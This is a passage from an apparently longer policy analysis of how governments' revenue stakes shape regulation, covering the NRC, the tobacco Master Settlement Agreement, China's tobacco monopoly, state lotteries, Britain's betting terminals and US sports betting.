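Supporters answer that removing a safeguard is visible and politically difficult. Karen, the fictional policy analyst in Adams's account of gambling regulation, could soften her advice without anyone noticing. If the law barred her agency from running lotteries, her superiors would have to ask parliament to change the law, and opponents would have a specific proposal to attack. A government will probably keep the safeguard when it would gain little by removing it, but may still remove it when it would gain a great deal.

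The NRC's history gives some support to both sides. Wellock and Boyle record that the agency survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. More recently, the government has kept the NRC but changed what it is asked to do. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes an executive order that directs the NRC to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development", which sounds much like the AEC's former role.

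The NRC made these changes publicly. It proposed eight rules for public comment in July and August 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. In October it completed the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, a rule that lets companies use test results from government demonstration reactors in their applications. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency received 136 comments and responded by clarifying that applicants must still meet every legal requirement.

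In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose warning the AEC had overridden in 1956. The committee will concentrate on new designs and other questions important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supported the change, and the committee would presumably still review a project like the 1956 fast breeder reactor near Detroit. But the NRC made the change through a direct final rule, which skips the usual round of comments on a proposal. The committee is hard to abolish because it exists under an act of Congress, but the NRC could reduce its role much more easily.

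The pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes mainly from demand for electricity, not from the government's desire for revenue. In *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, Acharya (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that soaring power needs require faster licensing. Safeguards against pressure to raise revenue could weaken in the same gradual way.

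A government can also leave a safeguard in place and bypass it. Congress still bans fees for export licences, but the administration charged for H200 sales through an import tariff instead. The president announced the 25 percent charge himself, so it was public, but he did not have to persuade Congress to change the law on fees, which would have been harder.

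## Whether states protected the cigarette makers that pay them

American states have shielded the largest cigarette makers from cheaper rivals, and most states once asked a judge to go easier on Philip Morris after it lost a fraud case. Over the same years, they raised cigarette taxes several times over and banned smoking in bars. The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement helps explain both. A state gives up very little settlement money when it persuades its residents to smoke less. But it can lose most of a year's payment if a company that pays goes bankrupt, or if the state fails to stop other companies from undercutting those that pay.

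### How the payments follow sales

Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the agreement in November 1998 with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. More than 45 companies eventually joined, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately. The states gave up their claims for the past and future cost of treating sick smokers, and the companies accepted the yearly payments and limits on advertising.

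The *Master Settlement Agreement*, as published by R.J. Reynolds (2024), sets a base payment of $9 billion for 2018 and every later year. An inflation adjustment raises the base by at least 3 percent a year. By the 2026 payment, the adjustment had added 144.4 percent to the base, according to NAAG's *Calculation of Inflation Adjustment Under MSA Exhibit C* (2026).

A volume adjustment then cuts the payment by 0.98 percent for each 1 percent that the four original companies' shipments fall below a base of 475.656 billion cigarettes. The companies shipped 109.9 billion in 2025, according to NAAG's *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999-2025* (2026). That is 76.9 percent below the base, so the payment falls by 75.4 percent. A final reduction of 11.07 percent accounts for the four states that settled separately.

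| Step | Payment due in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Base payment | $9.0 billion |
| After inflation | $22.0 billion |
| After the fall in shipments | $5.4 billion |
| After the reduction for the four other states | $4.8 billion |

The states had actually received $5.07 billion by 21 April, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026). Some of the difference comes from payments by smaller companies that joined later.

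The same formula shows what the states lose when Americans buy a million fewer packs, or 20 million fewer cigarettes:

(20 million ÷ 475.656 billion) × 0.98 × $22.0 billion × 0.8893 ≈ $806,000

That is about 81 cents a pack. The calculation assumes that the four original companies lose the sales and no other company gains them. It also leaves out a clause that gives states back some of the reduction for lower volume if the companies' cigarette profits rise far enough above their 1996 level. Because the inflation adjustment is always at least 3 percent, the amount at stake on each remaining pack grows every year, even as total payments shrink.

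However, the payments follow national sales, so all the states share the loss when sales fall in one of them. North Dakota received 0.39 percent of the 2026 money, so a million fewer packs would cost it about $3,100 in settlement payments, far less than the cigarette tax it would lose if its own residents stopped buying those packs. Even California, which receives the most, would lose only about $109,000 of settlement money, or 11 cents a pack. The settlement therefore gives a single legislature deciding on a smoking ban hardly any reason to want smoking to continue, though the states would have a sizeable one if they acted together.

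### A tax under another name

In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) estimated that the 1997 national deal, which failed in Congress, would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year in lost profits and brought governments about $13 billion a year. Smokers would have covered most of the cost through higher prices, and the states would in effect have collected a cigarette tax "under the name of 'settlement payments'".

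Bulow and Klemperer thought the smaller settlement of November 1998 was "equally bad". They objected that such deals let the companies raise prices together, which competition law would normally forbid, and kept new competitors from undercutting them.

The 1998 payments work much like a tax on each pack. The four companies divide the bill according to their current shipments, so a company that sells more cigarettes owes more. In an article summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), Bulow calculated that smokers in each of four states, Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina and Virginia, were paying over $100 million a year more than their state got back. He also found no link between what a state received and what smoking cost its Medicaid programme, although the states had sued to recover health costs.

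A disguised tax can still reduce smoking, and Bulow and Klemperer expected the settlement's higher prices to do so. But while every manufacturer pays an ordinary cigarette tax, the settlement bound only the companies that signed it, so others could sell cigarettes without the extra cost. The states then had to choose between letting the companies that paid them lose customers and passing laws to prevent it.

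### Laws against companies outside the deal

All the settling states adopted the model law attached to the agreement. It requires a cigarette maker that has not joined the agreement to put money into an escrow account, roughly what it would owe the states if it had signed. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the company can use this money only to pay a state that wins a judgment against it or settles with it, and gets back whatever remains after 25 years.

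The escrow laws were meant to remove the outsiders' price advantage over the settling companies. The agreement requires a law that "effectively and fully neutralizes the cost disadvantages" of the companies that signed. Cheap cigarettes are bad for health, as defenders of these laws argue, but a general tax increase would also have raised the price of the outsiders' cigarettes, while leaving their advantage in place. Yandle's bootleggers theory, which expects health arguments to help established sellers against competitors, fits this part of the settlement well.

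A state that neglects its escrow law risks losing money. Under the agreement, the settling companies may cut their payments if their share of the cigarette market falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level and outside economists find that the settlement was a significant cause. The cut is three percent for each point lost beyond those two, though a different formula applies when that further loss exceeds 16⅔ points. A state avoids the cut if it had the escrow law in force all year and "diligently enforced" it.

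When a state avoids the cut by proving that it enforced the law, its part of the cut passes to the other states. Suppose 50 states are each due $100 million, and the settling companies' market share has fallen five points below the threshold. The companies can then withhold 15 percent of the $5 billion total, or $750 million. If 45 states prove that they enforced the law, the whole cut falls on the other five, which are due only $500 million between them and so receive nothing.

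In 2013 arbitrators ruled that six states had not diligently enforced their laws in 2003. Missouri's regular payment fell from $135.2 million in 2013 to $41.6 million in 2014, and Maryland's from $145.8 million to $52.6 million, according to NAAG. Each also received about $24 million that year under a separate agreement about the arbitration. Missouri's payment returned to $132.3 million in 2015.

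Attorneys general now present enforcement as a way to earn the payments. In 2026 the Virginia Attorney General's Office announced a payment of nearly $110 million "for its diligent enforcement" of the agreement. After fighting the companies for years over disputed payments, Washington State recovered more than $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and others and about $66 million from Philip Morris, The Seattle Medium reports. States face no comparable penalty for neglecting their programmes to help people quit.

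The protection worked only partly. Companies outside the deal increased their market share from 3.8 percent in 1999 to 8.4 percent in 2003, according to NAAG's *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023). Their share fell to 5.7 percent by 2007, after many states tightened their escrow laws. By 2021 it had risen to 9.9 percent, measured slightly differently, and companies in the deal could have cut their payments by $1.64 billion, according to NAAG's *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2022).

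### The Illinois appeal bond

In March 2003, in *Price v. Philip Morris*, Illinois judge Nicholas Byron ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about the safety of "light" cigarettes. A company that appeals a judgment normally has to post a bond so that the winners can collect if the appeal fails. Byron set the bond at $12 billion.

Philip Morris told the states that it could not afford the bond and might miss the settlement payment of about $2.5 billion due to them on 15 April. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, attacked the warning in the group's press statement, *Philip Morris Threatens to Cut Off State Settlement Payments* (2003). In the headline, the group accused the company of seeking "special protection".

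The attorneys general of 37 states then asked Byron to lower the bond. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, they wanted one that would still protect the Illinois smokers but "would avoid any adverse effect on payments to the states". Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, asked the judge to consider the effect on public health, because some of the payments supported health programmes. In their brief, the attorneys general also said that the bond could "interfere with government functions", according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*.

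Jeffrey Harris, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified for the smokers that Philip Morris could raise its prices to pay for the bond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*. But on 14 April, the day before the payment was due, Byron cut the bond to a $6 billion note plus cash deposits.

An appeals court questioned that decision in July, and Byron restored the $12 billion bond in August. The Illinois Supreme Court reduced it again on 16 September, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*. Philip Morris then had to post only the $6 billion note and $800 million in deposits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris*. The same court overturned the verdict in December 2005.

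This is the most direct evidence that settlement money affected what state officials did. Officials who usually enforce consumer protection law against companies sought relief for one that a court had just found liable for fraud, and in their brief they cited the payments as a reason.

The states did not side with Philip Morris on everything. They told the company they would sue if it missed the payment, and they did not say the verdict was wrong. Bankruptcy might also have left Philip Morris unable to pay the Illinois smokers. The states' brief concerned the company's survival, not its cigarette sales, and a bankrupt Philip Morris could have kept making Marlboros while a court sorted out its debts.

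California and New York, the two very large recipients of cigarette makers' payments, did not sign the brief supporting Philip Morris, even though California stood to lose more than any other state. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris* puts California's potential loss at $330.7 million.

California's legislature did limit appeal bonds later in 2003, to $150 million in lawsuits against companies that had signed the settlement. Florida had passed a similar limit three years earlier, when a class action by smokers threatened to produce a punitive award too large for any company to post a bond for. The award came to $145 billion, and according to FindLaw, the legislature's action helped the companies avoid settling or going bankrupt. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, has since counted 47 states that limit appeal bonds or do not require them.

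Some of these caps cover all defendants, and business groups had wanted them for reasons unrelated to tobacco. A cap that covers only companies in the settlement is harder to explain without the payments, because it gives cigarette makers that pay the state a protection in court that rivals outside the settlement lack.

### Bonds sold against future payments

The threat in Illinois alarmed states partly because they were trying to raise cash by selling *tobacco bonds*, which give investors the right to future settlement money in return for a lump sum now. Philip Morris's warning upset these plans, according to a newspaper story reprinted by Reclaim Democracy. Virginia's underwriters told the state treasurer that they could not complete a sale meant to help the state's tobacco-growing regions. The warning also put in doubt California's plan to sell $2 billion of bonds to help with its deficit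 and a $4.2 billion sale in New York. Kansas had intended to use a bond sale to close a $105 million budget gap.

These states had come to depend on settlement money years before it was due. This dependence is severe because a state that spends the lump sum has no later payments to rely on.

Selling the settlement payments can also remove one of a state's financial stakes in smoking. Suppose a state that expects $100 million a year sells all of the payments to investors, who have no claim on the state if the money falls short. If smoking then falls 10 percent below the expected level, the investors lose about $10 million a year and the state loses no settlement income, even if its own anti-smoking policies caused the drop.

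In practice many states kept some of the risk. New York planned to back its bonds with income tax revenue as well as tobacco money, so taxpayers would have had to cover a shortfall. Other states sold only part of their payments. Bond contracts also commonly require the state to keep enforcing its escrow law, which gives investors a legal right to insist that the state protect the settling companies. A bond sale can therefore commit a state more firmly to protecting the companies even as it reduces the state's financial stake in smoking.

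### What states spend on prevention

States expect to collect $21.7 billion from tobacco in fiscal 2026. They are spending 3.4 percent of it on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. The group's *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* divides the revenue into $14.7 billion from taxes and $7 billion from settlements, including those of the four states that settled separately. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends that states spend $3.3 billion a year on this work, and they are spending $728.6 million, or 22 percent of that. Meeting the recommendation would take about 15 percent of their tobacco revenue.

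Alabama received $86.7 million from the settlement in 2026 and has budgeted $1.8 million for tobacco control, 3.2 percent of what the CDC recommends for the state.

The settlement led states to spend more on tobacco prevention at first. Before 1999, only Arizona, California and Massachusetts had spent their own money on it, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. Total spending reached $749.7 million in fiscal 2002, then fell to $538.2 million by 2005. It recovered, then fell again to $456.7 million in 2012, after the financial crisis. This year's total is close to the 2002 figure in dollars, but only a little over half of it after adjusting for inflation.

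The timing suggests that legislators cut prevention when budgets were tight, much as they cut other programmes. They may not have considered that the cuts would preserve tobacco revenue by keeping people smoking. Prevention is easy to cut because the illnesses it avoids lie decades ahead. Low spending is therefore good evidence that states wanted the money for other things, but it does little to show that they wanted people to smoke.

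Federal support has also shrunk. In April 2025 the government dismissed nearly all the staff of the CDC office that worked on smoking and helped state programmes, according to the American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control* (2026). In Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Report* (2026), health groups urged states to raise tobacco taxes to replace the lost federal money.

### Taxes, smoking bans and the fall in smoking

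States have already raised those taxes substantially. Bulow and Klemperer put the average state tax at 32 cents a pack in 1997. It is now $2.05, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Key State-Specific Tobacco-Related Data & Rankings* (2026). Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the tax has more than tripled in real terms, even if the two averages weight large and small states somewhat differently.

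Smoking has fallen to record lows, so if the states were trying to preserve the trade that pays them, they have largely failed. About a quarter of American adults smoked in 1997, and 9.9 percent do now. Among high school students the rate is 1.7 percent, though 7.8 percent use e-cigarettes. Shipments by the four original companies have dropped 73 percent since 1999.

The tax increases are weaker evidence than they seem that states did not protect cigarette makers, because a higher rate usually raises more money even as people smoke less. Each state also bears so little of the resulting fall in settlement payments that a state that cared only about revenue would still have reason to raise the tax.

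Smoking bans are a better test, because they reduce sales and bring in no revenue. More than half the states now forbid smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. North Dakota is one of them, but its voters imposed the ban in a 2012 ballot. In 2016 they rejected a proposal to raise the cigarette tax from 44 cents to $2.20. Voters made both decisions, so neither can be explained by the state government protecting its income.

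The national figures also don't show what states would have done without the settlement. Smoking has declined in other rich countries too, and American smokers might have quit faster if states had spent what the CDC recommends on tobacco control.

No study has settled whether states that depend more on tobacco money control tobacco less. The settlement offers a fairly good way to test this because it fixed each state's basic share in advance, so a state cannot increase its share by letting its residents smoke more. Bulow's finding that payments are unrelated to Medicaid costs also suggests that the shares were partly arbitrary, which would help a researcher separate the effect of the money from the effect of high smoking rates.

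Tobacco farming would complicate any comparison of states. Kentucky received $94.4 million in tobacco settlement money in 2026 while its prevention funding lagged, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* (2026). But Kentucky's farmers grew tobacco, and its politicians defended them, long before the settlement payments began. A convincing study would have to follow the same states over time and check whether unexpected gains or losses of tobacco money changed the laws they later passed.

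### China's tobacco monopoly

In China the government's stake is much larger, and the regulator and the seller are the same organisation. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration licenses shops, controls production and helps set tobacco policy. China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly all the country's cigarettes. The two share leaders and offices, and people in China describe them as one institution with two names.

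The organisation reported paying 1.54 trillion yuan (about $215 billion) to the state for 2024, equal to roughly 7 percent of the combined general budget revenue of China's central and local governments. American states get less than 2 percent of their tax revenue from tobacco. China's smokers buy about 2.4 trillion cigarettes a year, about 15 times as many as Americans.

China joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005, but its record since then is weak. The government published a draft national ban on smoking in indoor public places in 2014 and had not adopted one ten years later, although Beijing, Shanghai and other cities passed their own. Cigarette packs carry written warnings without the pictures of disease that many countries require. The tobacco administration has had a seat on the government body that carries out the treaty, the kind of influence that the treaty's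 Article 5.3 tells governments to prevent. Surveys found that the share of people aged 15 and over who smoked fell slowly, from 28.1 percent in 2010 to 23.2 percent in 2024.

The monopoly's double role meant that the same officials could decide whether a cigarette tax discouraged smoking or only moved money within the state. When the government raised the tax in 2009, the monopoly absorbed the increase and left retail prices largely unchanged, so smokers had no new reason to quit. The treasury still gained, because the monopoly paid more of its income as tax. When the government raised the tax again in 2015, the monopoly also raised its prices, and cigarette sales fell that year and the next.

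China differs from the United States in too many other ways for a simple comparison to isolate the effect of the monopoly. About half of Chinese men smoke, cigarettes are a customary gift, and health campaigners cannot sue the government or organise a ballot as they can in North Dakota. Thailand is a useful check because its government also owns a cigarette maker, but its health ministry leads on tobacco control. In 2019 Thailand became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours from the pack.

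## Whether lotteries turned states into promoters of gambling

American states run lotteries and forbid anyone else to, so the state both sells the tickets and decides how much selling to allow. Every state banned lotteries until New Hampshire opened one in 1964, and 45 states now have one. In *Selling Hope* (1989), the economists Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook described an "about-face from prohibition to promotion". The National Gambling Impact Study Commission, a federal inquiry, repeated the phrase in *Gambling in the United States* (1999).

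A government that sells lottery tickets has to choose the games, the shops and the slogans, and each choice affects how much people gamble. When it taxes cigarettes, by contrast, it can leave the advertising to the manufacturers.

### How a lottery divides each dollar

A lottery agency designs games, supplies tickets to shops, pays the winners and hands the profit to the state. *State Lotteries at the Turn of the Century* (Clotfelter, Cook and colleagues, 1999) found that 14 of the 38 lotteries then operating belonged to a government department, most often the revenue department. The rest were separate agencies, a few exempt from civil service rules to let them operate more "like a business". All answered to elected officials. According to the National Gambling Impact Study Commission's *Gambling Regulation*, those officials constantly pressed lottery directors to at least maintain revenue.

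In fiscal 2024, players bought $104.7 billion of lottery tickets and won back $70.2 billion (Simon 2026, *Sales of Lottery Tickets Nearly Doubled and Prizes More Than Doubled*). After running costs, the states kept $29.7 billion (Coombs, Madonia and colleagues 2026, *Gambling with State Budgets*).

| Share of ticket sales | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | 55% | 67% |
| Running costs | 12% | 5% |
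| Kept by the state | 33% | 28% |

(The 1997 costs include commissions to shops, which the 2024 figures may treat differently.)

The state's share of lottery revenue works like a tax, though it isn't listed on the player's receipt. Clotfelter and colleagues calculated that it was equivalent to an 85 percent excise tax in 1985, when the average tax was 49 percent on tobacco and 43 percent on liquor. By 1997 the lottery's rate had fallen to about 61 percent.

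Lotteries supply a small part of public revenue. Their 2024 profit equals 0.8 percent of the $3.63 trillion that state and local governments raised from their own sources, a total taken from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *State and Local General Revenues by Source, by State, 2024*. The share is larger for the states alone. The Boston Fed's *New England's Lotteries* puts it at about 1.5 percent of general state revenue in New England in fiscal 2022, and 2.8 percent in Rhode Island. The National Gambling Impact Study Commission nevertheless thought that many states had become dependent on the money, because legislators who dislike raising taxes regard it as "painless". A state that closed a lottery earning $1 billion a year would have to replace the money from a source the public would notice more.

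### Advertising under looser rules

State lotteries spent $400 million on advertising in 1997, about 1 percent of sales. North Carolina's lottery spent $54 million on advertising and marketing in fiscal 2025, according to the state auditor's *Education Lottery Audit* (2026). The president of Louisiana's lottery told BIZ Magazine that its mission was "to maximize revenue for the state" securely and responsibly.

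The Federal Trade Commission requires companies that run sweepstakes to state the odds of winning, but its advertising standards do not cover state lotteries, because those are arms of government. The National Gambling Impact Study Commission asked Congress in 1999 to end this exemption, but it still exists, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Why Do States Continue to Run Lotteries?*. In 1999 federal law also restricted broadcast advertising by private casinos. The Clinton administration defended those restrictions before the Supreme Court, arguing that the advertisements would reach compulsive gamblers at home. States were advertising their own lotteries on television and radio at the time.

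For the commission, Clotfelter and colleagues reviewed the marketing plans of 25 lotteries. More than half the plans used the size of the prize as a theme, while 16 percent mentioned the odds and 12 percent included appeals to play more often. An Arizona advertisement for a new bingo game included the line "chances are good that you can be $10,000 richer", but the one-in-five odds it gave were for winning a prize of any size.

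Players were less gullible than these advertisements might suggest. In a 1998 national survey, 63 percent of those who had played in the past month thought that lotteries paid back 25 cents or less of each dollar, when they actually averaged 55 cents. Players may still have overestimated their chance of winning a jackpot. The commission also found no clear evidence that lotteries deliberately targeted poor people, and about half the marketing plans contained no analysis of customers.

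It is unclear how much extra gambling the advertising causes. Massachusetts treasurer Deborah Goldberg, whose office oversees the state's lottery, asked legislators to raise the lottery's advertising budget by two-thirds, to $10 million, according to Public Gaming's *Predicting flat lottery sales, Goldberg seeks big ad budget increase*. That implies an existing budget of $6 million, for a lottery expected to earn $1.05 billion. North Carolina spent nine times as much on advertising and marketing and earned about the same profit. The two states may count different things as advertising, and Massachusetts also attracts players by paying out an unusually large share in prizes, 74 percent in fiscal 2024.

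Evidence from Missouri also raises doubts about whether lottery advertising works. An earlier state audit found that lottery proceeds rose while the advertising budget fell by about $16.7 million. The Missouri State Auditor's *Auditor Fitzpatrick releases report examining the impact of advertising expenditures* (2026) reports that the state later spent more on advertising and transferred less to education. Neither audit separates the effect of advertising from other influences on sales, such as large jackpots. The budgets do show that states want their residents to gamble more and pay to encourage it.

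### Who buys the tickets

About half of American adults played a lottery in the year before the 1998 survey, but a small minority supplied most of the money. Clotfelter and colleagues estimated that the top 5 percent of players accounted for 54 percent of sales and the top 20 percent for 82 percent. The median player spent $40 a year, and if every player had spent only that, sales would have fallen by 87 percent.

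Adams argued that governments draw much of their gambling revenue from problem gamblers. The survey's spending figures show a similar reliance on heavy players, but they do not identify who was addicted. A player entered the top 5 percent by spending $1,040 a year, or $20 a week, which some people can easily afford. Still, a lottery director who lost the heaviest players would struggle to meet revenue targets, and the commission recommended that states reduce their dependence on such players.

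Households with incomes below $50,000 spent roughly the same amount on lottery tickets whatever their income, so tickets took a larger share of the poorest households' budgets. The difference may have widened since then. According to the National Taxpayers Union, which opposes state lotteries, *The Economist* found in 2024 that people in the poorest 1 percent of zip codes spent about $600 a year, while those in the richest 1 percent spent about $150.

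### From weekly draws to online slots

In 1973 nearly all lottery sales came from raffles, in which players waited days or weeks for a draw. Scratch-off tickets, which gave an immediate result, were just appearing then, and by 1997 they made up 42 percent of sales. The National Gambling Impact Study Commission urged states to cut back on new games and to ban instant games that imitated casino games.

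North Carolina's lottery introduced "digital instants", online games that mimic slot machines. Their sales grew from nothing in fiscal 2023 to $2.6 billion in fiscal 2025, or 40 percent of the lottery's total sales. Total sales rose by 51 percent over those two years, from $4.3 billion to $6.6 billion, but transfers to education rose only from $1.02 billion to $1.08 billion, falling from 23 to 16 percent of sales.

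The new games return about 87 percent of stakes as prizes, which leaves at most 13 cents of each dollar for costs and schools. A player must bet at least $1.77 on them to bring schools what the average dollar of sales brought in 2023. Players lose much less than the sales figure because they bet their winnings again. At an 87 percent payout, they lose about $340 million on $2.6 billion of bets. But people who treat gambling addiction worry about frequent, fast bets, and the lottery's income from these games depends on such bets.

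The lottery's managers blamed the weak transfers partly on unusually low jackpots in the big multistate games, according to EdNC's *North Carolina Education Lottery revenue up, but less money went to schools*. Two drawings exceeded $800 million in fiscal 2025, compared with six the year before. The managers may be right, because transfers then recovered. News From The States reports that in the first eleven months of fiscal 2026 the lottery raised $1.04 billion for education, about $45 million more than a year earlier, while sales of digital instants grew by 22 percent.

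The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor advised the legislature to decide on the lottery's objective. It suggested three options: raising the most money for education, providing a minimum percentage for education, or balancing the two. It did not include limiting how much North Carolinians gamble as an option.

Clotfelter and colleagues described a lottery with that objective in 1999. Their "Sumptuary Lottery" would sell tickets to people who already wanted them, publish the odds, and drop persuasive advertising and the most enticing games. It would keep the high implicit tax to discourage play. Virginia's original lottery law similarly restricted advertising, allowing only informational ads. By fiscal 2024, after also introducing online games, Virginia was paying out 80 percent of sales in prizes, the highest share of any state. This restriction did not prevent the state from promoting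 gambling through faster games and better odds.

Massachusetts opened its online lottery in July 2026. Goldberg estimated that it could bring in an extra $70 million in its first fiscal year, according to GBH's *You can now play the state's lottery games online if you're 21* (2026). The profits go to grants for early childhood education.

### What schools gain from an earmark

Most states earmark their lottery profits, and education is the most common purpose. Earmarks are a weak safeguard because money is fungible. North Carolina's 2025 budget is an unusually clear example. It raised lottery funding for school transport from about $21.4 million to more than $180 million a year, according to EdNC, but cut ordinary transport funding by roughly $160 million, which left the total almost unchanged.

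Across many states and years, school districts received more of each dollar of lottery profit when states earmarked the money for schools. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) compared school spending in lottery states that earmarked the profits for schools with spending in those that did not. It found that 50 to 70 cents of an earmarked dollar reached local school districts, against about 30 cents when the profit went into the state's general fund. Districts spent at least 80 percent of what they received on schools, so an earmarked dollar raised school spending by at least 40 to 56 cents.

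*Does Earmarking Matter?*, a paper from Stanford, estimated that an earmarked dollar raised education spending by about 36 cents more than an unearmarked one. Evans and Zhang's figures imply a gap of 20 to 40 cents. If lottery money were perfectly fungible, there would be no gap. Perhaps legislators feel bound by the promise, or expect voters to notice if they break it too openly.

Lottery earmarks for higher education have had less encouraging results. *Supplement or Supplant?* (Bell, Wehde and Stucky, 2020) compares changes in states that adopted these earmarks with changes elsewhere, using data from all 50 states for 1990 to 2009. College funding rose slightly and merit-based scholarships rose a lot, but need-based aid fell. Since poor households spend a larger share of their budgets on lottery tickets, some of the money probably moved from poorer families to better-off ones.

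Earmarks can also distort decisions about gambling. In the 1999 review, 28 percent of the marketing plans included messages about the good that lottery money did for the state. The commission objected that this made buying a ticket look like supporting a social programme.

The recipients of lottery money also gain an interest in ticket sales. Nebraska's lottery sales fell by more than 16 percent in fiscal 2025, and transfers to its beneficiaries fell by nearly $10 million, according to Nebraska Public Media's *State lottery sales are down*. The Nebraska Environmental Trust gets its whole operating budget from the lottery, and its director said it would have to award fewer or smaller grants. Nebraska's fund for compulsive gamblers receives $500,000 plus 1 percent of the proceeds, so it also has less to spend when people buy fewer tickets. Neither body appears to have campaigned for more gambling,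 but a legislator who proposed limiting the lottery would have to explain the lost money to conservationists as well as to the budget office.

Schools can become such a constituency too. Lottery money used to cover between 6 and 10 percent of spending from New Hampshire's education trust fund and now covers almost 17 percent, according to the New Hampshire Fiscal Policy Institute's *The State Lottery Has Grown, Becoming More Important for Public Education*. North Carolina's schools rely much less on their lottery, which supplied 3.5 percent of their funding, excluding construction, in fiscal 2024.

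### Britain's betting machines

In 2018 the British government restricted a form of gambling that brought it substantial revenue, and the argument over losing that money was public. Fixed-odds betting terminals are gaming machines in betting shops, on which customers could stake £100 every 20 seconds. In May the government announced that it would cut the maximum stake to £2, the strictest limit in the £2 to £30 range recommended by the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry. Holyrood's *UK Government to slash maximum stake on 'crack cocaine' gambling machines* gives an estimate that the cut would cost the Treasury £1.1 billion over three years.

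The UK Government said from the start that it would link the change to an increase in Remote Gaming Duty, a tax on online gaming companies, "to protect funding for vital public services". The law firm CMS reported a rumour that the Treasury had resisted so large a cut and agreed only on condition that the duty rose. The government's announcement does not confirm this rumour.

In the October Budget, the chancellor, Philip Hammond, set the cut for October 2019, six months later than campaigners had called for. Tracey Crouch, the sports minister who had led the gambling review, resigned three days after the Budget over a delay she called "unjustifiable", according to Racing Post's *Sports minister Tracey Crouch resigns in government row over FOBT cut*. In her resignation letter, quoted by The Christian Institute, a campaign group, she wrote that gamblers would lose more than £1.6 billion on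 the machines between the announcement and the cut.

The culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, gave two reasons for the date. Betting shops needed time to plan for job losses, and the money from the machines "has to be replaced or public services will have less funding", according to Holyrood's *UK minister resigns over delay fixed odds betting terminals crackdown*. He thought the higher duty and the lower stake should start together.

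More than 70 MPs then set out to block the October date. On 14 November Wright moved the cut forward to April 2019, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Government in climbdown over maximum betting machine stakes amid Commons revolt* (2018). The government also brought the tax rise forward. A statement by the MP Craig Tracey says the duty would rise from 15 percent to 21 percent when the stake fell.

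Replacing the revenue made the restriction easier to adopt, but tying the two measures to one date meant that any delay to the tax also delayed the restriction. On the £1.1 billion estimate, six months of the old stake was worth roughly £180 million to the Treasury. But the government later found that it could raise the duty in April after all, which suggests that revenue alone had never required the delay. Concern for jobs may explain it, or pressure from the industry, as critics suspected. A government could avoid this problem by raising the replacement tax first and holding the money until the restriction begins.

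The government also increased its fiscal stake in another form of gambling by replacing income from betting shops with income from online gaming. Replacing it with income tax or fuel duty would not have had this effect. The government raised Remote Gaming Duty again in April 2026, from 21 to 40 percent, in a package of gambling taxes meant to bring in over £1 billion a year, according to HM Treasury's *The Tax Treatment of Remote Gambling*. A minister who wants to restrict online slots will now face the same objection that Crouch faced, with more money at stake.

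### Sports betting and the lottery's losses

In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had confined betting on single games to Nevada. By mid-2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia had legalised sports betting. Most leave the betting to private companies and tax what they keep after paying winners, at rates from 6.75 percent in Nevada to 51 percent in New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. Oversight has developed less evenly than taxation. MassBudget (2025), a Massachusetts research group, argues that regulators still need better information about who gambles and how companies target problem gamblers.

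Legislators often presented legal sports betting as a source of new money for public services. Coombs and colleagues tested this with lottery figures from 42 states for 2012 to 2023. They compared changes in states where betting had begun with changes in states where it had not yet begun. Lottery profits fell by 10 to 13 percent. Combined revenue from the lottery and sports betting fell by an estimated 5 to 8 percent. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change, but it makes a rise of more than 3.4 percent unlikely.

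States keep far more of what people spend on lotteries than of what they bet on sports. Of every $100 bet, the state received about $30 from a lottery and $1.59 from sports betting. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because sports bettors win back more than $91 of each $100 and can bet it again. The state received about 86 cents of each dollar that gamblers lost on the lottery and about 18 cents of each dollar they lost on sports.

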